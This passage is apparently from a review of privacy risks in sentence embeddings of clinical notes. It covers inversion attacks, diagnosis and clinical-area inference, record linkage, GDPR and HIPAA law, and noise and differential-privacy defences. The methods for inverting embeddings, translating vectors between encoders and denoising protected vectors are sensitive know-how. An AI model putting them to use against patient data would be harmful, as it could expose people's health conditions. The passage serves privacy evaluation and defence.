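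Zhu and colleagues, whose label-name method needs the encoder but no labelled notes, had much less success with medical notes than with biographies. They used 4,668 emergency triage notes averaging 54 words. One target was the patient's disposition, such as admission or discharge. Direct comparison got this right for 53.8% of notes, and comparison with rebuilt text for 50.4% to 52.1%. Zhu and colleagues do not report how many dispositions were possible or how common each was. If there were two equally common dispositions, these results would be little better than chance.

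For blood pressure, the other target, rebuilding the text first lowered accuracy from 43% to at most 25%. Zhu and colleagues conclude that an attacker can infer details such as a patient's health condition, but neither medical attribute they tested is a diagnosis. The weak results are also not evidence that clinical area would be hard to infer, because a triage note usually states the complaint it is about, while staff may decide the disposition hours later.

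Ondov, Chang and colleagues (2026) went further in *ctELM* and decoded embeddings into fluent medical text. They used published clinical trial abstracts, which average 304 tokens. A small network called an adapter converts an abstract's vector into the format a language model uses for words. The model can then respond to a request such as "Provide the text of the abstract" when given the vector instead of the text. They trained this system on 190,654 abstracts and tested it on 2,500 others. As a privacy test, this setup assumes that the attacker knows the encoder and has a large collection of similar texts.

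A language model judged whether each output described the same trial as the original, with the same condition, design, treatment and type of patient. The average score was only 0.34 out of 1. The best version of Vec2Text scored 0.26, even though it received a separate vector for each section of the abstract.

The errors are more informative than the score because they show that an output can get the drug and the numbers wrong and still reveal what kind of treatment the trial tested. One output replaced tropisetron with granisetron, which also prevents nausea. Another replaced telithromycin with clarithromycin, and both are antibiotics for pneumonia. The system also changed the number of patients from 463 to 1,000. Ondov and colleagues chose these examples from 25 outputs that they reviewed by hand. They did not count how often the drug class or the medical field was right, so the examples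 don't show how common this is.

An attacker could not reliably spot such mistakes from the style of the output. The system scored 0.92 for fluency. In a separate test, Ondov and colleagues gave it the averages of pairs of vectors, which correspond to no real trial. Two medically trained members of the team compared the resulting abstracts with real ones and mistook the invented abstract for the real one in 44% of 50 pairs.

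The same study gives better evidence about two broad attributes, the sex and age of a trial's participants. To find a direction for sex, Ondov and colleagues trained a linear classifier on the vectors of 100 abstracts about single-sex trials. Half were real, and a language model had made the other half by reversing the participants' sex. When the researchers moved other vectors far enough along this direction, the participants in the decoded abstracts changed from men to women or the reverse. Moving vectors along a similar direction for age changed the participants from children to older adults. If a single direction controls an attribute, a linear probe should be able to predict that attribute from the vector.

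The vectors also grouped by subject without labels. While preparing the training data, Ondov and colleagues reduced each abstract's vector to five numbers and found 121 topic clusters. But an abstract is a tidy summary of one study, and the researchers caution that their system may not work on clinical notes.

### Single diagnoses from frozen embeddings

Xu and Dray (2025), in *Federated Learning for ICD Classification with Lightweight Models and Pretrained Embeddings*, tested how well individual diagnoses can be predicted from embeddings of real hospital text. Their labels are International Classification of Diseases (ICD) codes, which hospitals assign to each patient's stay. They used discharge summaries from MIMIC-IV-Note and kept only codes with at least 200 examples. This left 121,344 summaries with 1,085 ICD-10 codes and 207,817 summaries with 1,267 codes from the older ICD-9.

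Xu and Dray used six public encoders, each of which turned every summary into one vector of 768 to 1,536 numbers. They kept the encoders frozen, meaning not adjusted to the task, and trained small neural networks on the vectors to predict all the codes that applied to each summary. An attacker in the same position would know the encoder and have many labelled notes. Anyone with approved access to MIMIC-IV could get such notes, although a classifier trained on one hospital's notes might do worse on another's.

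The table shows the best results on a fixed training and test split. Micro F1 pools the decisions on all codes, so common codes dominate it. Macro F1 gives a rare code as much weight as a common one.

| Codes scored | ICD-10 | ICD-9 |
|---|---|---|
| All codes, micro F1 | 0.396 | 0.433 |
| All codes, macro F1 | 0.271 | 0.293 |
| 50 commonest codes, average F1 | 0.480 | 0.503 |
| 10 commonest codes, average F1 | 0.624 | 0.624 |

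The classifier with the best ICD-10 micro F1 found 48% of the codes that applied, and 34% of the codes it assigned were right. An attacker who read its output for one patient would see more false diagnoses than true ones. But with output for thousands of patients, the attacker could identify a group in which a particular disease was much more common than usual.

Xu and Dray do not report what a guess without the vectors would score, and this matters most for the common codes. If a fraction $p$ of patients has a code, assigning it to everyone gives a precision of $p$ and a recall of 1, so

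$$F_1=\frac{2p}{1+p}$$

If a third of patients have a code, assigning it to every patient gives an F1 of 0.50. The score of 0.624 for the ten most common codes may therefore be only a modest improvement on guessing, depending on how common they are. Micro F1 has a similar problem. If each patient has 15 codes and an attacker gives everyone the same ten common ones, of which 2.5 are right on average, the attacker's micro F1 is 0.20, half of what the classifier achieved.

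Macro F1 is the lowest figure in the table, but it is better evidence that the vectors reveal diagnoses. If patients had 15 codes each, the average ICD-10 code would apply to 1.4% of patients, and assigning every code to everyone would give a macro F1 of at most 0.03. The classifier scored 0.271, about nine times as high. Guessing could reach that score only if the number of codes per patient were implausibly large.

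For comparison, Xu and Dray cite PLM-ICD, a model that reads the text itself and is fully fine-tuned for the task. Its micro F1 is 0.585 on ICD-10 and 0.626 on ICD-9. Over ten random splits, the best classifiers on frozen vectors averaged 0.411 and 0.435, about 70% of those scores. PLM-ICD probably had to choose from a longer list of codes, including rare ones that Xu and Dray removed, so the gap on the same codes may be wider.

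The attack would also take little compute once the attacker had the vectors and labels. Networks with a single hidden layer did about as well as deeper ones, and the largest network had about seven million parameters, which is tiny by the standards of language models.

The encoders that produced these vectors accepted up to 8,192 tokens, and fewer than 1% of the summaries reached that limit. Xu and Dray's classifiers inferred diagnoses from embeddings of texts far longer than the 128-token limit in Morris and colleagues' tests, though Xu and Dray did not attempt inversion.

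### Embeddings as a privacy layer

Xu and Dray nevertheless describe the embeddings as a privacy layer. They argue that encoders discard details of wording and word order, so an inversion method may recover an approximate paraphrase but not the exact text. They also state that vectors of 768 to 1,536 numbers make reconstruction impractical.

Xu and Dray may well be right that nobody can recover the exact wording of a discharge summary of several thousand tokens. But the size of the vectors does not support this claim, since Vec2Text recovered 92% of short Wikipedia passages exactly from vectors of 768 numbers. Xu and Dray's classifiers also infer diagnoses from the same vectors, so much of the medical content is exposed even if the wording is protected.

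Their system has a stronger safeguard. As long as it works as intended, no outsider sees an embedding, so the protection does not depend on whether anyone can invert one. They designed the system for federated learning, in which several hospitals train a model together without pooling their records. Each hospital keeps its embeddings on its own machines and sends only its classifier's parameters to a central server, which averages the parameters from all the hospitals and returns the result. In a simulation with 20 hospitals, this gave a micro F1 of 0.399 on ICD-10, practically the same as training on all the data in one place.

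If one hospital's database of vectors leaked, another participating hospital would be unusually well placed to interpret it. The technique lets hospitals share a diagnostic tool without sharing their records, so each hospital would already have the encoder and the finished classifier. It would not need labelled notes or further training to classify the leaked vectors.

### Translating vectors from an unknown encoder

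Xu and Dray's classifiers work only on vectors from the encoder they were trained with. The translator in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, called vec2vec, removes that restriction. It relies on the conjecture that encoders trained for the same purpose arrange texts similarly, even if the numbers in their vectors look unrelated.

An input adapter converts a vector from either the unknown or the known encoder into a shared format. A central network processes it, and an output adapter converts the result into the format of either encoder. The two collections of training vectors come from different texts, so the software cannot compare a translation with the correct answer. Training instead imposes indirect requirements. A second network tries to distinguish translated vectors from real ones, and the translator learns to fool it. Similarities between pairs of vectors should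 survive translation, so two heart notes that were close together should remain close. A vector converted into the shared format and straight back should also return to where it started. So should one translated to the other encoder and back, which training enforces by minimising

$$\mathbb{E}_x\|F_2(F_1(x))-x\|^2+\mathbb{E}_y\|F_1(F_2(y))-y\|^2$$

Here $F_1$ translates vectors $x$ from the unknown encoder, $F_2$ translates vectors $y$ in the opposite direction, and $\mathbb{E}$ denotes an average.

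For the medical test, the researchers used 8,192 MIMIC-III records and 2,673 disease descriptions. MedCAT, a program that finds medical concepts in text, had labeled each record with the descriptions that applied. The researchers compared each record's vector with the embedded descriptions and took the ten closest. They counted the attempt as a success if at least one of the ten applied to the record.

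When the same encoder embedded both the records and the descriptions, the success rate was 76% for Granite, 88% for GTR, 96% for Stella, 97% for E5 and 100% for GTE. This required no translation or labelled notes. The next table shows the results when the records and descriptions came from different encoders. The researchers treat Stella, E5 and GTE as one family because all three developed from BERT.

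| Encoders | Number of pairs | Success after translation | Success without translation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same family | 6 | 36–90% (average 53%) | 40–98% (average 66%) |
| Different families | 14 | 9–36% (average 20%) | 3–20% (average 9%) |

The highest figure for translated vectors, 90%, comes from translating Stella's vectors into GTE's format. It is misleading on its own because the attack succeeded for 98% of records without translation. Translation made the attack less successful for all six pairs within the BERT family. It helped for 12 of the 14 pairs from different families, but even there the attack produced a correct disease for only about one record in five on average.

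### What the disease figures measure

A success in this test may reveal little about a patient, because nine of the ten diseases can be wrong and the attacker does not know which one is right. The correct one may also be minor or long-standing. The labels come from a program that looks for medical concepts in the text, so they record what a note mentions, which is not quite the same as what doctors diagnosed.

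The researchers also do not report how often guessing would succeed. If $m$ of the 2,673 descriptions apply to a record, ten random guesses include at least one of them with a probability of about

$$1-\left(1-\frac{m}{2673}\right)^{10}$$

This is 0.4% for a record with one disease, 7% for one with 20 and 17% for one with 50. Random guessing is also a weak baseline. If half the records mentioned high blood pressure, an attacker who always listed it would succeed at least half the time without looking at a vector.

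For encoder pairs from different families, the untranslated vectors give a rough baseline, because the two encoders' formats are incompatible. Their average success rate of 9% suggests roughly how often an arbitrary list contains a correct disease. Translation raises the average to 20%, but a fixed list of common diseases might do better. The results of 96% to 100% with the right encoder are harder to attribute to luck, though the comparison may still return a few broad disease names for almost every record. Scoring each list against a different patient's diseases would show how much of the success depends on the individual vector.

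The researchers also do not say how long the records are or whether they are complete notes. They describe the records only as "pseudo re-identified", meaning that invented names replace the ones removed for privacy. The five encoders read at most 512 tokens, so they would have cut off the end of a long discharge summary. If the records were instead short statements of a patient's conditions, matching them with disease names would be much easier than matching ordinary notes.

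The test also favors the attacker in one respect. The researchers trained the translator on a million general passages, drawn from questions and Wikipedia answers, that they had embedded with the supposedly unknown encoder. A thief with only a hospital's vectors would have no such passages and would have to train on those clinical vectors and on vectors of whatever text they had. The medical results do not show whether this would work better or worse.

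More accurate translation did not always make disease inference more successful. After translation from Granite's format into GTR's, 60% of vectors were closest to the correct record's GTR vector, but disease inference succeeded for only 19% of records. With GTE as the target, only 8% were closest to the correct record's vector, but disease inference succeeded for 36%. The disease test depends on how well the target encoder matches records with disease names, and GTE did this best. A translated vector can therefore be too inaccurate to identify a record and still be close to the vector for the name of one of its diseases.

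Training vec2vec usually took one to seven days on a graphics processor, and when the two encoders came from different families, only 3 of 15 attempts reached the researchers' target within a fixed training limit. Training also required many vectors. In one experiment, 50,000 vectors from the unknown encoder worked almost as well as a million, but with 10,000 the translations matched the right text only 1% of the time.

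Dar (2025), in *mini-vec2vec*, replaced the neural networks with a single matrix. The software finds clusters in each collection and pairs them across collections by comparing how similar each cluster is to the others in its own collection. It then calculates a matrix that rotates one set of vectors onto the other, and refines it by repeatedly matching nearby vectors. According to Dar, this matches or exceeds the original method's alignment with about 60,000 vectors and an ordinary processor. Alignment that takes fewer resources makes the attack feasible for more people, but it does not by itself make disease names easier to infer from a translated vector.

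### From diagnoses to clinical area

If every note had exactly one diagnosis, the clinical area could be inferred correctly at least as often as the diagnosis, because a correct diagnosis would identify the area and a wrong one might still fall within it.

The argument fails when a patient has several diagnoses, as hospital patients usually do. Suppose the patient in the chest-pain note also has diabetes and a history of depression. The vec2vec test would count "depression" as a success, and predicting the diabetes code would raise Xu and Dray's scores, but an attacker could not infer from either diagnosis that the note came from cardiology. The most common codes may be the least helpful, because many describe chronic conditions that occur on every ward. The F1 of 0.624 for the ten most common codes is therefore weaker evidence about clinical area than it appears.

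Other features of the scores make the clinical area look harder to infer than it probably is. If a classifier predicts heart failure for a patient with a heart attack, Xu and Dray's test counts two errors, one for the code it wrongly assigned and one for the code it missed. Both codes are in the ICD-10 chapter on diseases of the circulatory system, so a classifier could make many such errors and still identify the right clinical area.

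It is reasonable to expect that an attacker who knows the encoder and has labelled notes can often infer the clinical area. Xu and Dray's macro F1 shows that the vectors of real discharge summaries carry information about individual diagnoses, and encoders built for search tend to group texts by subject. But this is an extrapolation, and none of these studies supports a particular accuracy for clinical area. The case is weaker for an attacker who has only vectors, because the clustering scores are low and vary widely between collections. The evidence is too weak for even a rough estimate when the attacker must translate from an unrelated encoder.

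Someone with the predictions from Xu and Dray's experiment could supply part of the missing figure without embedding any new notes. They could group the 1,085 ICD-10 codes by chapter and check how often the chapter of the patient's main diagnosis ranked first. ICD chapters do not correspond exactly to hospital departments, since an infection or injury can be treated on many different wards, but they are much closer to clinical area than single codes are. The result could be compared directly with the share of patients in the largest chapter.

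## When knowing the clinical area discloses something about a person

An attacker who correctly infers that a note belongs to cardiology learns something about the patient only if they have some idea whose note it is. Even then, the disclosure may not harm the patient.

### Topic, person and harm

Knowing that a note is about psychiatry tells us only about a text, but knowing that Maria Keller, an invented example, has been a psychiatric patient tells us about a person, so learning it is a personal disclosure. Harm may follow from that disclosure, for example if Keller's employer finds out and passes her over for promotion.

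Personal disclosure is a matter of degree. Suppose an attacker has a vector that a classifier labels "psychiatry" and suspects that the note is Keller's. The probability that Keller has been a psychiatric patient is then roughly

$$P=q\,r+(1-q)\,b$$

where $q$ is the probability that the note is Keller's, $r$ is the probability that a note with this label really is psychiatric, and $b$ is the share of the hospital's patients who have a psychiatric note. If $q$ is 0.8, $r$ is 0.9 and $b$ is 0.05, the probability is 73%. If the attacker knows only that Keller is one of 10,000 patients, $q$ is 0.0001 and the probability stays at about 5%. The classifier is equally accurate in both cases, so its accuracy alone cannot show how much it discloses about a person.

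Recovered wording does not always disclose something about a person either. In *Clinically Grounded Privacy Evaluation of Medical LMs*, Ronaghi, Tonekaboni and colleagues (2026) further trained a language model on 378,035 notes from family doctors. They measured separately how much of a patient's notes the model reproduced word for word and whether it disclosed a sensitive diagnosis. When they prompted it with a patient's appointment details, 36% of the tokens that matched the patient's notes were template text, such as section headings and standard lists of symptoms the patient did not have.

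How much harm a disclosure can do depends on the clinical area. With a clinician's help, Ronaghi and colleagues chose six diagnoses whose disclosure can lead to stigma, discrimination or legal trouble: depression, post-traumatic stress disorder, anxiety, bipolar disorder, abortion and HIV. Four of the six belong to psychiatry, so the label "psychiatry" would reveal much of what makes them sensitive. The label "gynaecology" would reveal much less about abortion, because most gynaecology visits have nothing to do with it.

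A wrong inference can also cause harm. An employer who mistakenly concludes that Keller has a psychiatric illness may treat her just as badly as one who is right.

### The argument that a coarse attribute is harmless

The case for ignoring clinical area has three premises, each true of some databases but not in general. They are that the label names nobody, that thousands of patients in a large hospital share it, and that anyone who knows which clinic owns the database may be able to guess it anyway. If all three are true, an organisation needs to worry only about whether an attacker can recover the wording.

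The label does not name anyone, but databases often store identifiers and dates with the vector, and the attacker may know things about the patient that the database does not contain.

The number of patients who share a label matters only if the attacker cannot narrow down the candidates. Thousands of people may have cardiology notes, but perhaps only one of them is a 52-year-old woman who visited on 3 March.

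If the database owner's specialty reveals the clinical area, it does so for every patient the attacker can identify. The embedding adds nothing in that case and may not be the source of the disclosure, but the patient's condition is still exposed, so this premise does not show that the database is safe to lose.

### Linking a vector to a person

Linkage means connecting a record to a person, or to another record about the same person, through shared details. Suppose a colleague of Keller's obtains a copy of a hospital's vector database. Each record contains a vector, a visit date, an age and a sex, but no name. The colleague knows Keller's age and remembers which day she was at the hospital. They filter the records by these details, find one that fits, and run a classifier on its vector. Removing names does not prevent this. Fritz and Pfleger (2026), two lawyers who write about the EU's rules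 on anonymisation, also note that combinations of attributes and links with other datasets can still identify people.

The knowledge needed for linkage can be ordinary. Ronaghi and colleagues tested what their language model would disclose to people who knew different amounts about a patient. Given only facts that an acquaintance might know, such as age, occupation and marital status, the model's output was no better than chance at showing who had a sensitive diagnosis. They then added details that billing staff or members of the household might know: the patient's name and date of birth, the date of the last visit, the doctor's name and the location of the practice. With these details, a randomly chosen patient with an abortion in their history ranked above one without in 91% of comparisons, and the figure for HIV was 82%. These percentages do not carry over to embeddings, because the model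 had memorised notes during training, which is a different kind of leak from a stored vector. But clinical databases often store the same appointment details alongside the vectors.

The text itself can also supply the link. In *Exploring the Privacy-Preserving Properties of Word Embeddings*, Abdalla, Abdalla and colleagues (2020) trained an older kind of embedding, with one vector per word, on 400,000 consultation notes. The patients' names in the notes were fake, to protect the real patients, and the researchers first removed 99% of them to imitate a de-identification program that misses a few. They could correctly reconstruct up to 68.5% of the remaining full names from the word vectors. The distance between a patient's name and a diagnostic code also differed significantly depending on whether the patient's doctor had billed for that code.

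Abdalla and colleagues estimated that 0.02% to 0.15% of patients might have their full name linked to a diagnosis in this way, or 20 to 150 people in a collection covering 100,000 patients. These rates do not apply to sentence embeddings, which work differently. But Morris and colleagues recovered names from embedded hospital notes, so a name that a de-identification program misses can survive in sentence embeddings too.

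### When everyone in the group shares the same value

A common safeguard against linkage is $k$-anonymity, which makes records less specific, for example by replacing exact ages with ten-year bands, until every record looks the same as at least $k-1$ others. An attacker who knows Keller's details then finds at least $k$ matching records and has at most a $1/k$ chance of picking hers at random.

Suppose six records match and all six are psychiatric. The colleague cannot tell which one is Keller's but still learns that hers is psychiatric, and the same would be true if there were six hundred matches, all psychiatric. If only three of the six were psychiatric, the colleague would put the probability that hers is at 50%, which is still ten times the hospital's base rate of 5%.

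A stricter safeguard, $l$-diversity, requires each group to contain several different values of the sensitive attribute. A vector database can appear to pass this check, or avoid it altogether, because the check examines only labelled columns. If the database has no column for clinical area, the software does not check that attribute, although a classifier could infer it from the vectors. If the software treated the vector as an identifying detail, nearly every record would be unique and the database would fail $k$-anonymity even for $k=2$.

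### Five databases

The argument that revealing the clinical area is harmless is strongest for a file of vectors with no identifiers attached. A thief who labels one vector "cardiology" without knowing whose note it came from has learned a topic but nothing about any patient. The thief could still link the vector to a patient if the note contained a name, which an inversion attack might recover, or if they know the encoder and can guess the text closely enough to check the guess.

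Suppose the vector is stored with a patient number and the label is "psychiatry". A stranger couldn't identify the patient from the number, but a ward clerk or an insurer may be able to look it up, and a relative may have seen it on an appointment letter. To them, the label would reveal something personal and potentially damaging about the patient. "Radiology" in the same record would reveal little, because patients with all sorts of conditions have scans.

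At a cancer clinic, every note might belong to oncology. The base rate is then 100%, and the corrected score is undefined because its denominator is zero. Anyone who can identify a patient in the database already knows that the person has visited a cancer clinic, so the vectors disclose no more about the area than a list of patient numbers would. The vectors may still reveal something narrower, such as whether a patient has lymphoma or leukaemia, so a privacy test for this clinic should use those narrower labels. It should also look for the occasional note that is not mainly about cancer, such as a psychiatric consultation, because the clinic's specialty would not lead anyone to expect it.

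A series of vectors for one patient can reveal more than any one of them alone. If the labels run from obstetrics to emergency medicine to psychiatry within three months, a reader may suspect a mental health crisis after a birth. The sequence can also help identify the patient. Suppose each label provides two bits of information, well below the 5.3 bits it would provide if there were 40 equally common areas. Six visits then provide 12 bits, enough to distinguish 4,096 sequences. In a hospital with 100,000 patients, about 24 would share a typical sequence, and knowing the month of one visit might reduce that to two.

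Evidence from real notes supports this concern. In *Privacy-Aware, Public-Aligned*, Casey, Dunbar and colleagues (2025) searched about 89,000 discharge summaries from three Scottish hospitals for indirect identifiers and found six kinds, including rare diseases or events, mental health, and contact with the police. Where one kind appeared, others often followed in later reports, and the risk of identification depended partly on how often the patient attended. An attacker with only coarse labels would see much less detail than these summaries contain, but a patient number would link the labels into a history in the same way.

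The last database belongs to an employer, which stores an embedding of each question that staff ask an internal assistant. Each embedding is stored under the employee's account, so the company can identify the person without linking to other data. Nobody could infer an employee's health from the company's line of business, so a medical topic stands out. But the question may not concern the employee's own health. Someone who asks about antidepressants may be worried about a parent or drafting the company's sick-leave policy. Five such questions in a fortnight would make a personal reason more likely, and a manager might act on the suspicion without checking. Of the five databases, this one may pose the greatest risk of harm from a mistaken inference.

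### Personal data in European law

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to personal data, which Article 4(1) defines as "any information relating to an identified or identifiable natural person". A person can be identified indirectly, for instance through an identification number. The definition therefore covers the psychiatry vector with a patient number, at least while the hospital holds it, even though the record contains no name.

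Opinion 05/2014, by the group of regulators that preceded the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), gives three tests for judging whether data are anonymous.

| Test | What an attacker might do | With stored vectors of clinical notes |
|---|---|---|
| Singling out | Isolate the records of one individual | Use a patient number, or a rare combination of date, age and ward |
| Linkability | Connect two records about the same person or group | Match patient numbers, or find notes that share copied text and so have very similar vectors |
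| Inference | Deduce an attribute with significant probability | Train a classifier for clinical area |

Recovering the exact text is not one of the tests, although it could help an attacker with all three. An organisation that reports only that inversion failed has therefore not answered the regulators' questions. If data fail a test, the Opinion calls for a thorough assessment of the risk of identification, but does not automatically treat the data as personal. It also warns that $k$-anonymity does not prevent inference, because everyone in a group may share the same value.

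Whether data are personal can also depend on who holds them. In *EDPS v SRB* (2025), the Court of Justice of the EU considered comments that the Single Resolution Board, an EU agency that deals with failing banks, had collected from shareholders and creditors of the collapsed Spanish bank Banco Popular. The agency passed some of the comments to the consultancy Deloitte in pseudonymised form, with codes in place of names. The Court held that pseudonymised data may not be personal for a recipient if the codes effectively prevent that recipient from identifying anyone. The case arose under a separate regulation for EU institutions, but according to Data Protection Report's *Pseudonymised data could fall outside data protection law* (2025), the findings apply equally to the GDPR because the two laws define personal data in essentially the same way.

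A hospital might send coded vectors to a hosting company and keep the list that matches codes to patients. The vectors remain personal data for the hospital, but they may not be for the company if it has no realistic way to identify the patients. The hospital cannot use this as a reason not to tell patients that the company will receive their data. The Court held that the duty to disclose recipients depends on whether the organisation that collected the data can identify the people concerned, regardless of whether the recipient can.

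The company's position depends on the means that it or someone else is reasonably likely to use to identify a patient. Mondaq's *Major contributions by the CJEU on the concepts of pseudonymisation* lists the relevant factors, which include cost, time, available technology and technological developments. Research on inversion provides direct evidence about these factors. If a cheap public method can recover surnames from the vectors, the codes offer little protection. Inferring "cardiology" does not identify anyone by itself, but it could help pick out a patient when the company also holds visit dates.

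The EDPB's *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), a draft from July, take the same approach, so data can be anonymous for one organisation and personal for another. The EDPB accepted comments until 30 October. According to Sidley's *EDPB Publishes Draft Guidelines on Anonymisation* (2026), the final version will replace Opinion 05/2014.

The definition may also change. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a set of amendments to EU digital law. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard explains that the new definition would depend on whether a specific organisation can identify a person by the means it is likely to use. The EDPB and the European Data Protection Supervisor objected that this would narrow the concept further than the Court had. The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced the member states' position on 21 October 2026. White's *EU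 member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*, published a day later, reports that they want to keep the existing definition and add an amendment on pseudonymisation. The European Parliament still had to settle its position before negotiations could begin, so the existing definition remained in force.

### Health data that someone must infer

Article 9 of the GDPR prohibits processing certain sensitive kinds of personal data, including data concerning health, unless an exception applies. One exception covers medical care, so a hospital may store embeddings of its notes for that purpose even if they count as health data. It would need another exception to use them for something else.

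Someone has to infer the clinical area from a vector. The Court dealt with inferred facts in 2022 in case C-184/20. Lithuanian law required certain officials and heads of publicly funded bodies to declare their private interests, and an ethics commission published most of each declaration online. A reader could deduce a person's sexual orientation from the name of their spouse or partner, even though it was not stated in the declaration.

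According to the law firm Wiggin's summary of the judgment, data likely to reveal sensitive information indirectly still receive the stronger protection of Article 9. That article refers to data "revealing" political opinions or religious beliefs but data "concerning" health or sex life, which could mean that health data need a more direct link to a person's health. In the judgment, which the legal database BAILII reproduces, the court rejected that reading because Article 4(15) defines health data as data that "reveal" information about a person's health, and because a narrow reading would weaken the protection the law is meant to give.

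This reasoning clearly helps a patient whose vector reveals a clinical area, as long as someone can identify the patient. It is less clear how reliable the inference must be, because the judgment sets no threshold. A partner's name supports a fairly confident conclusion, but a classifier may be right only 60% of the time. The missing threshold matters little for hospitals, because Article 4(15) expressly includes data about health care services that reveal a person's health status. It matters more for the employer, whose logs are not medical records and become health data only through what someone could infer from them.

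### The two HIPAA routes

US law has a narrower focus. Rijo (2026), in *Explaining de-identification*, describes the purpose of de-identification as legal rather than technical, because the law regulates data that identifies a person. HIPAA allows two methods of de-identification, Safe Harbor, which requires removing 18 listed identifiers, and Expert Determination, in which an expert assesses the risk.

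Clinical area is not one of the 18 identifiers that Safe Harbor requires a hospital to remove, so a de-identified record may still say "psychiatry". The hospital must remove patient numbers and exact visit dates, and it must have no actual knowledge that the remaining information could be used to identify a patient. It is hard to say whether an embedding counts as an identifier. The last item on the list covers any other unique identifying number, characteristic or code, and an embedding is nearly unique to its text, but a stranger usually could not connect it to a person. If the original note contained a name, deleting the name field may not be enough, because the name may be recoverable from the embedding.

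Expert Determination suits embeddings better. The expert must consider who will receive the data and what other information is reasonably available to them, so the expert can take evidence about inversion and linkage into account. But both routes are about identification, and neither has a separate test for inference like the one in Opinion 05/2014. A group of records all marked "psychiatry" could therefore pass if the risk of identifying any one patient were small enough.

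HIPAA also covers only certain organisations, mainly health care providers, insurers and the companies that handle data for them, so it would not normally apply to the employer's assistant logs, but the GDPR would.

### What regulators have said about embeddings

The GDPR, the HIPAA rules and Opinion 05/2014 do not mention sentence embeddings, and neither of the two court cases involved them, so an organisation has to apply general tests to its vectors. The closest comparison in Opinion 05/2014 is hashing, which it treats as pseudonymisation, not anonymisation, partly because an attacker can hash likely inputs and compare the results. Someone who knows the encoder can similarly embed likely texts and compare the vectors.

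European regulators have addressed embeddings more directly in guidance on language models. Hamburg's data protection authority argued in a 2024 discussion paper, *Large Language Models and Personal Data*, that such models do not store personal data, partly because their embeddings represent relationships between fragments of words. The EDPB was more cautious. Its Opinion 28/2024 requires a case-by-case assessment of whether a model trained on personal data is anonymous, and a model qualifies only if the likelihood of extracting personal data from it is insignificant.

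The Hamburg and EDPB documents both concern what a model retains from its training text. A vector database stores a separate vector for each passage, often with an identifier beside it, so the Hamburg argument does not readily extend to it. The EDPB's test is easier to apply because it depends on what someone could extract by means reasonably likely to be used.

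## What protective measures do to wording and to attributes

An organisation can protect stored embeddings by changing the vectors, encrypting them or restricting who can read them. Most tests of these measures run an inversion attack and measure how much of the text it still recovers. A measure that passes such a test may still leave a note's clinical area easy to infer, and few studies also check whether attributes can be inferred.

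### Random noise

The simplest change is to add a small random amount to every number in the vector:

$$y=e+\eta,\qquad \eta\sim\mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2 I)$$

Here $e$ is the original vector, $y$ is the one the organisation stores, and $\eta$ is a list of independent random numbers with standard deviation $\sigma$. A common choice is $\sigma=0.01$. In a vector of 768 numbers, this noise moves the vector by about $0.01\times\sqrt{768}\approx0.28$. If the original has length 1, its cosine similarity with the noisy version is about 0.96.

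Noise of this size badly damages ordinary inversion. *Shadow Queries for Private Retrieval in Vector Databases* (Feng, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tested it on NFCorpus, a medical search collection, with each document cut to 32 tokens. The BLEU score for Vec2Text fell from 0.83 to 0.05, while NDCG, a 0–1 score for the ranking of search results, fell only from 0.211 to 0.206. The protection is weaker than the low BLEU score suggests, because ROUGE-1, which measures single-word overlap, was still 0.37.

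Noise can obscure the wording of a note and still leave its clinical area identifiable. Suppose two versions of a note differ in one word and their vectors are 0.02 apart. An attacker who knows the text is one of the two, and picks the version closer to the noisy vector, will be wrong 16% of the time. An inversion attack has to make many such choices, usually among far more than two candidates.

A linear probe for clinical area takes a fixed weighted sum of all 768 numbers, so most of the random changes cancel out. If the weight vector has length 1, the noise typically shifts the probe's score by 0.01. If cardiology and dermatology notes score 0.3 apart on average, the noise will change the answer only for notes that were already very close to the dividing line.

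The private search system of Hua and colleagues allowed far fewer successful reconstructions but left the topic score almost unchanged. Enough noise would hide the topic too. At the highest noise levels in *Ghost Vectors*, the vectors no longer resembled the originals, which would also make them useless for search.

### Inversion that allows for the noise

Feng and colleagues attacked the noisy vectors with a model trained on clean ones. *Denoising-Aware Inversion* (August 2026) tests an attacker who prepares for the noise. This attacker can submit texts to the protected encoder but receives only noisy vectors. They can estimate the noise level, $\sigma$, by submitting the same text repeatedly. With 768 numbers per vector, ten submissions typically give an estimate within about 1%.

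Vec2Text compares the stored vector with the vector of each guess, and both are noisy. Even a perfect guess therefore appears to be about 0.39 away from its target, and the corrector may change it to fix an error that is only noise.

The new attack cleans both vectors before it compares them. Its denoiser is a network $h$ that learns without seeing a clean vector, by minimising

$$\|h(y)-y\|^2+2\sigma^2\,\mathrm{div}\,h(y)-d\sigma^2$$

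where $d$ is the number of entries in the vector and $\mathrm{div}\,h$ measures how strongly the output follows small changes in the input. Averaged over the noise, this quantity equals the squared distance between the denoiser's output and the clean vector, which the attacker cannot measure directly. A network that returned its input unchanged would score $d\sigma^2$, exactly the average squared size of the noise. To do better, it must learn which differences between vectors come from the texts.

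The researchers trained the attack on up to seven million texts and tested it on outputs of up to 32 tokens. The table gives BLEU on a 0–100 scale.

| Text and encoder | No noise | Noise, Vec2Text trained on noisy vectors | Noise, attack with denoiser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web questions and passages, GTR-base | 62.5 | 19.2 | 48.8 |
| Web questions and passages, GTE-base | 43.9 | 12.5 | 31.5 |
| Medical exam questions | 66.9 | 17.4 | 48.7 |

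In each row, the denoiser recovered between 61% and 68% of what the noise had removed. Doubling the noise without retraining the attack lowered the GTR-base score from 48.8 to 39.7. The noise therefore gave only partial protection against an attacker who can query the encoder and has the resources for the training. Exam questions are tidier than patient notes, so the figures may not apply to a hospital's database. The study did not test attribute inference, for which an attacker with a linear probe would hardly need a denoiser.

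### Differential privacy and its budget

Differential privacy offers a formal way to decide how much noise to add. Its local version suits an organisation that protects each vector before sending it elsewhere. It requires a randomised procedure $M$ to satisfy

$$\Pr[M(x)\in O]\le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(x')\in O]$$

for any two texts $x$ and $x'$ and any set of outputs $O$. The number $\varepsilon$, called the privacy budget, limits how much more likely an output can be for one text than for another. A smaller budget gives stronger protection, and with a budget of 0 the output reveals nothing about the text.

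Suppose an attacker considers 40 clinical areas equally likely, so the chance that a note belongs to cardiology is 2.5%. Seeing a vector protected with a privacy budget of 1 can raise that chance to at most 6.5%. With a budget of 5, the limit is 79%. Budgets add up, so six notes about one patient, each protected with a budget of 1, have a combined budget of 6.

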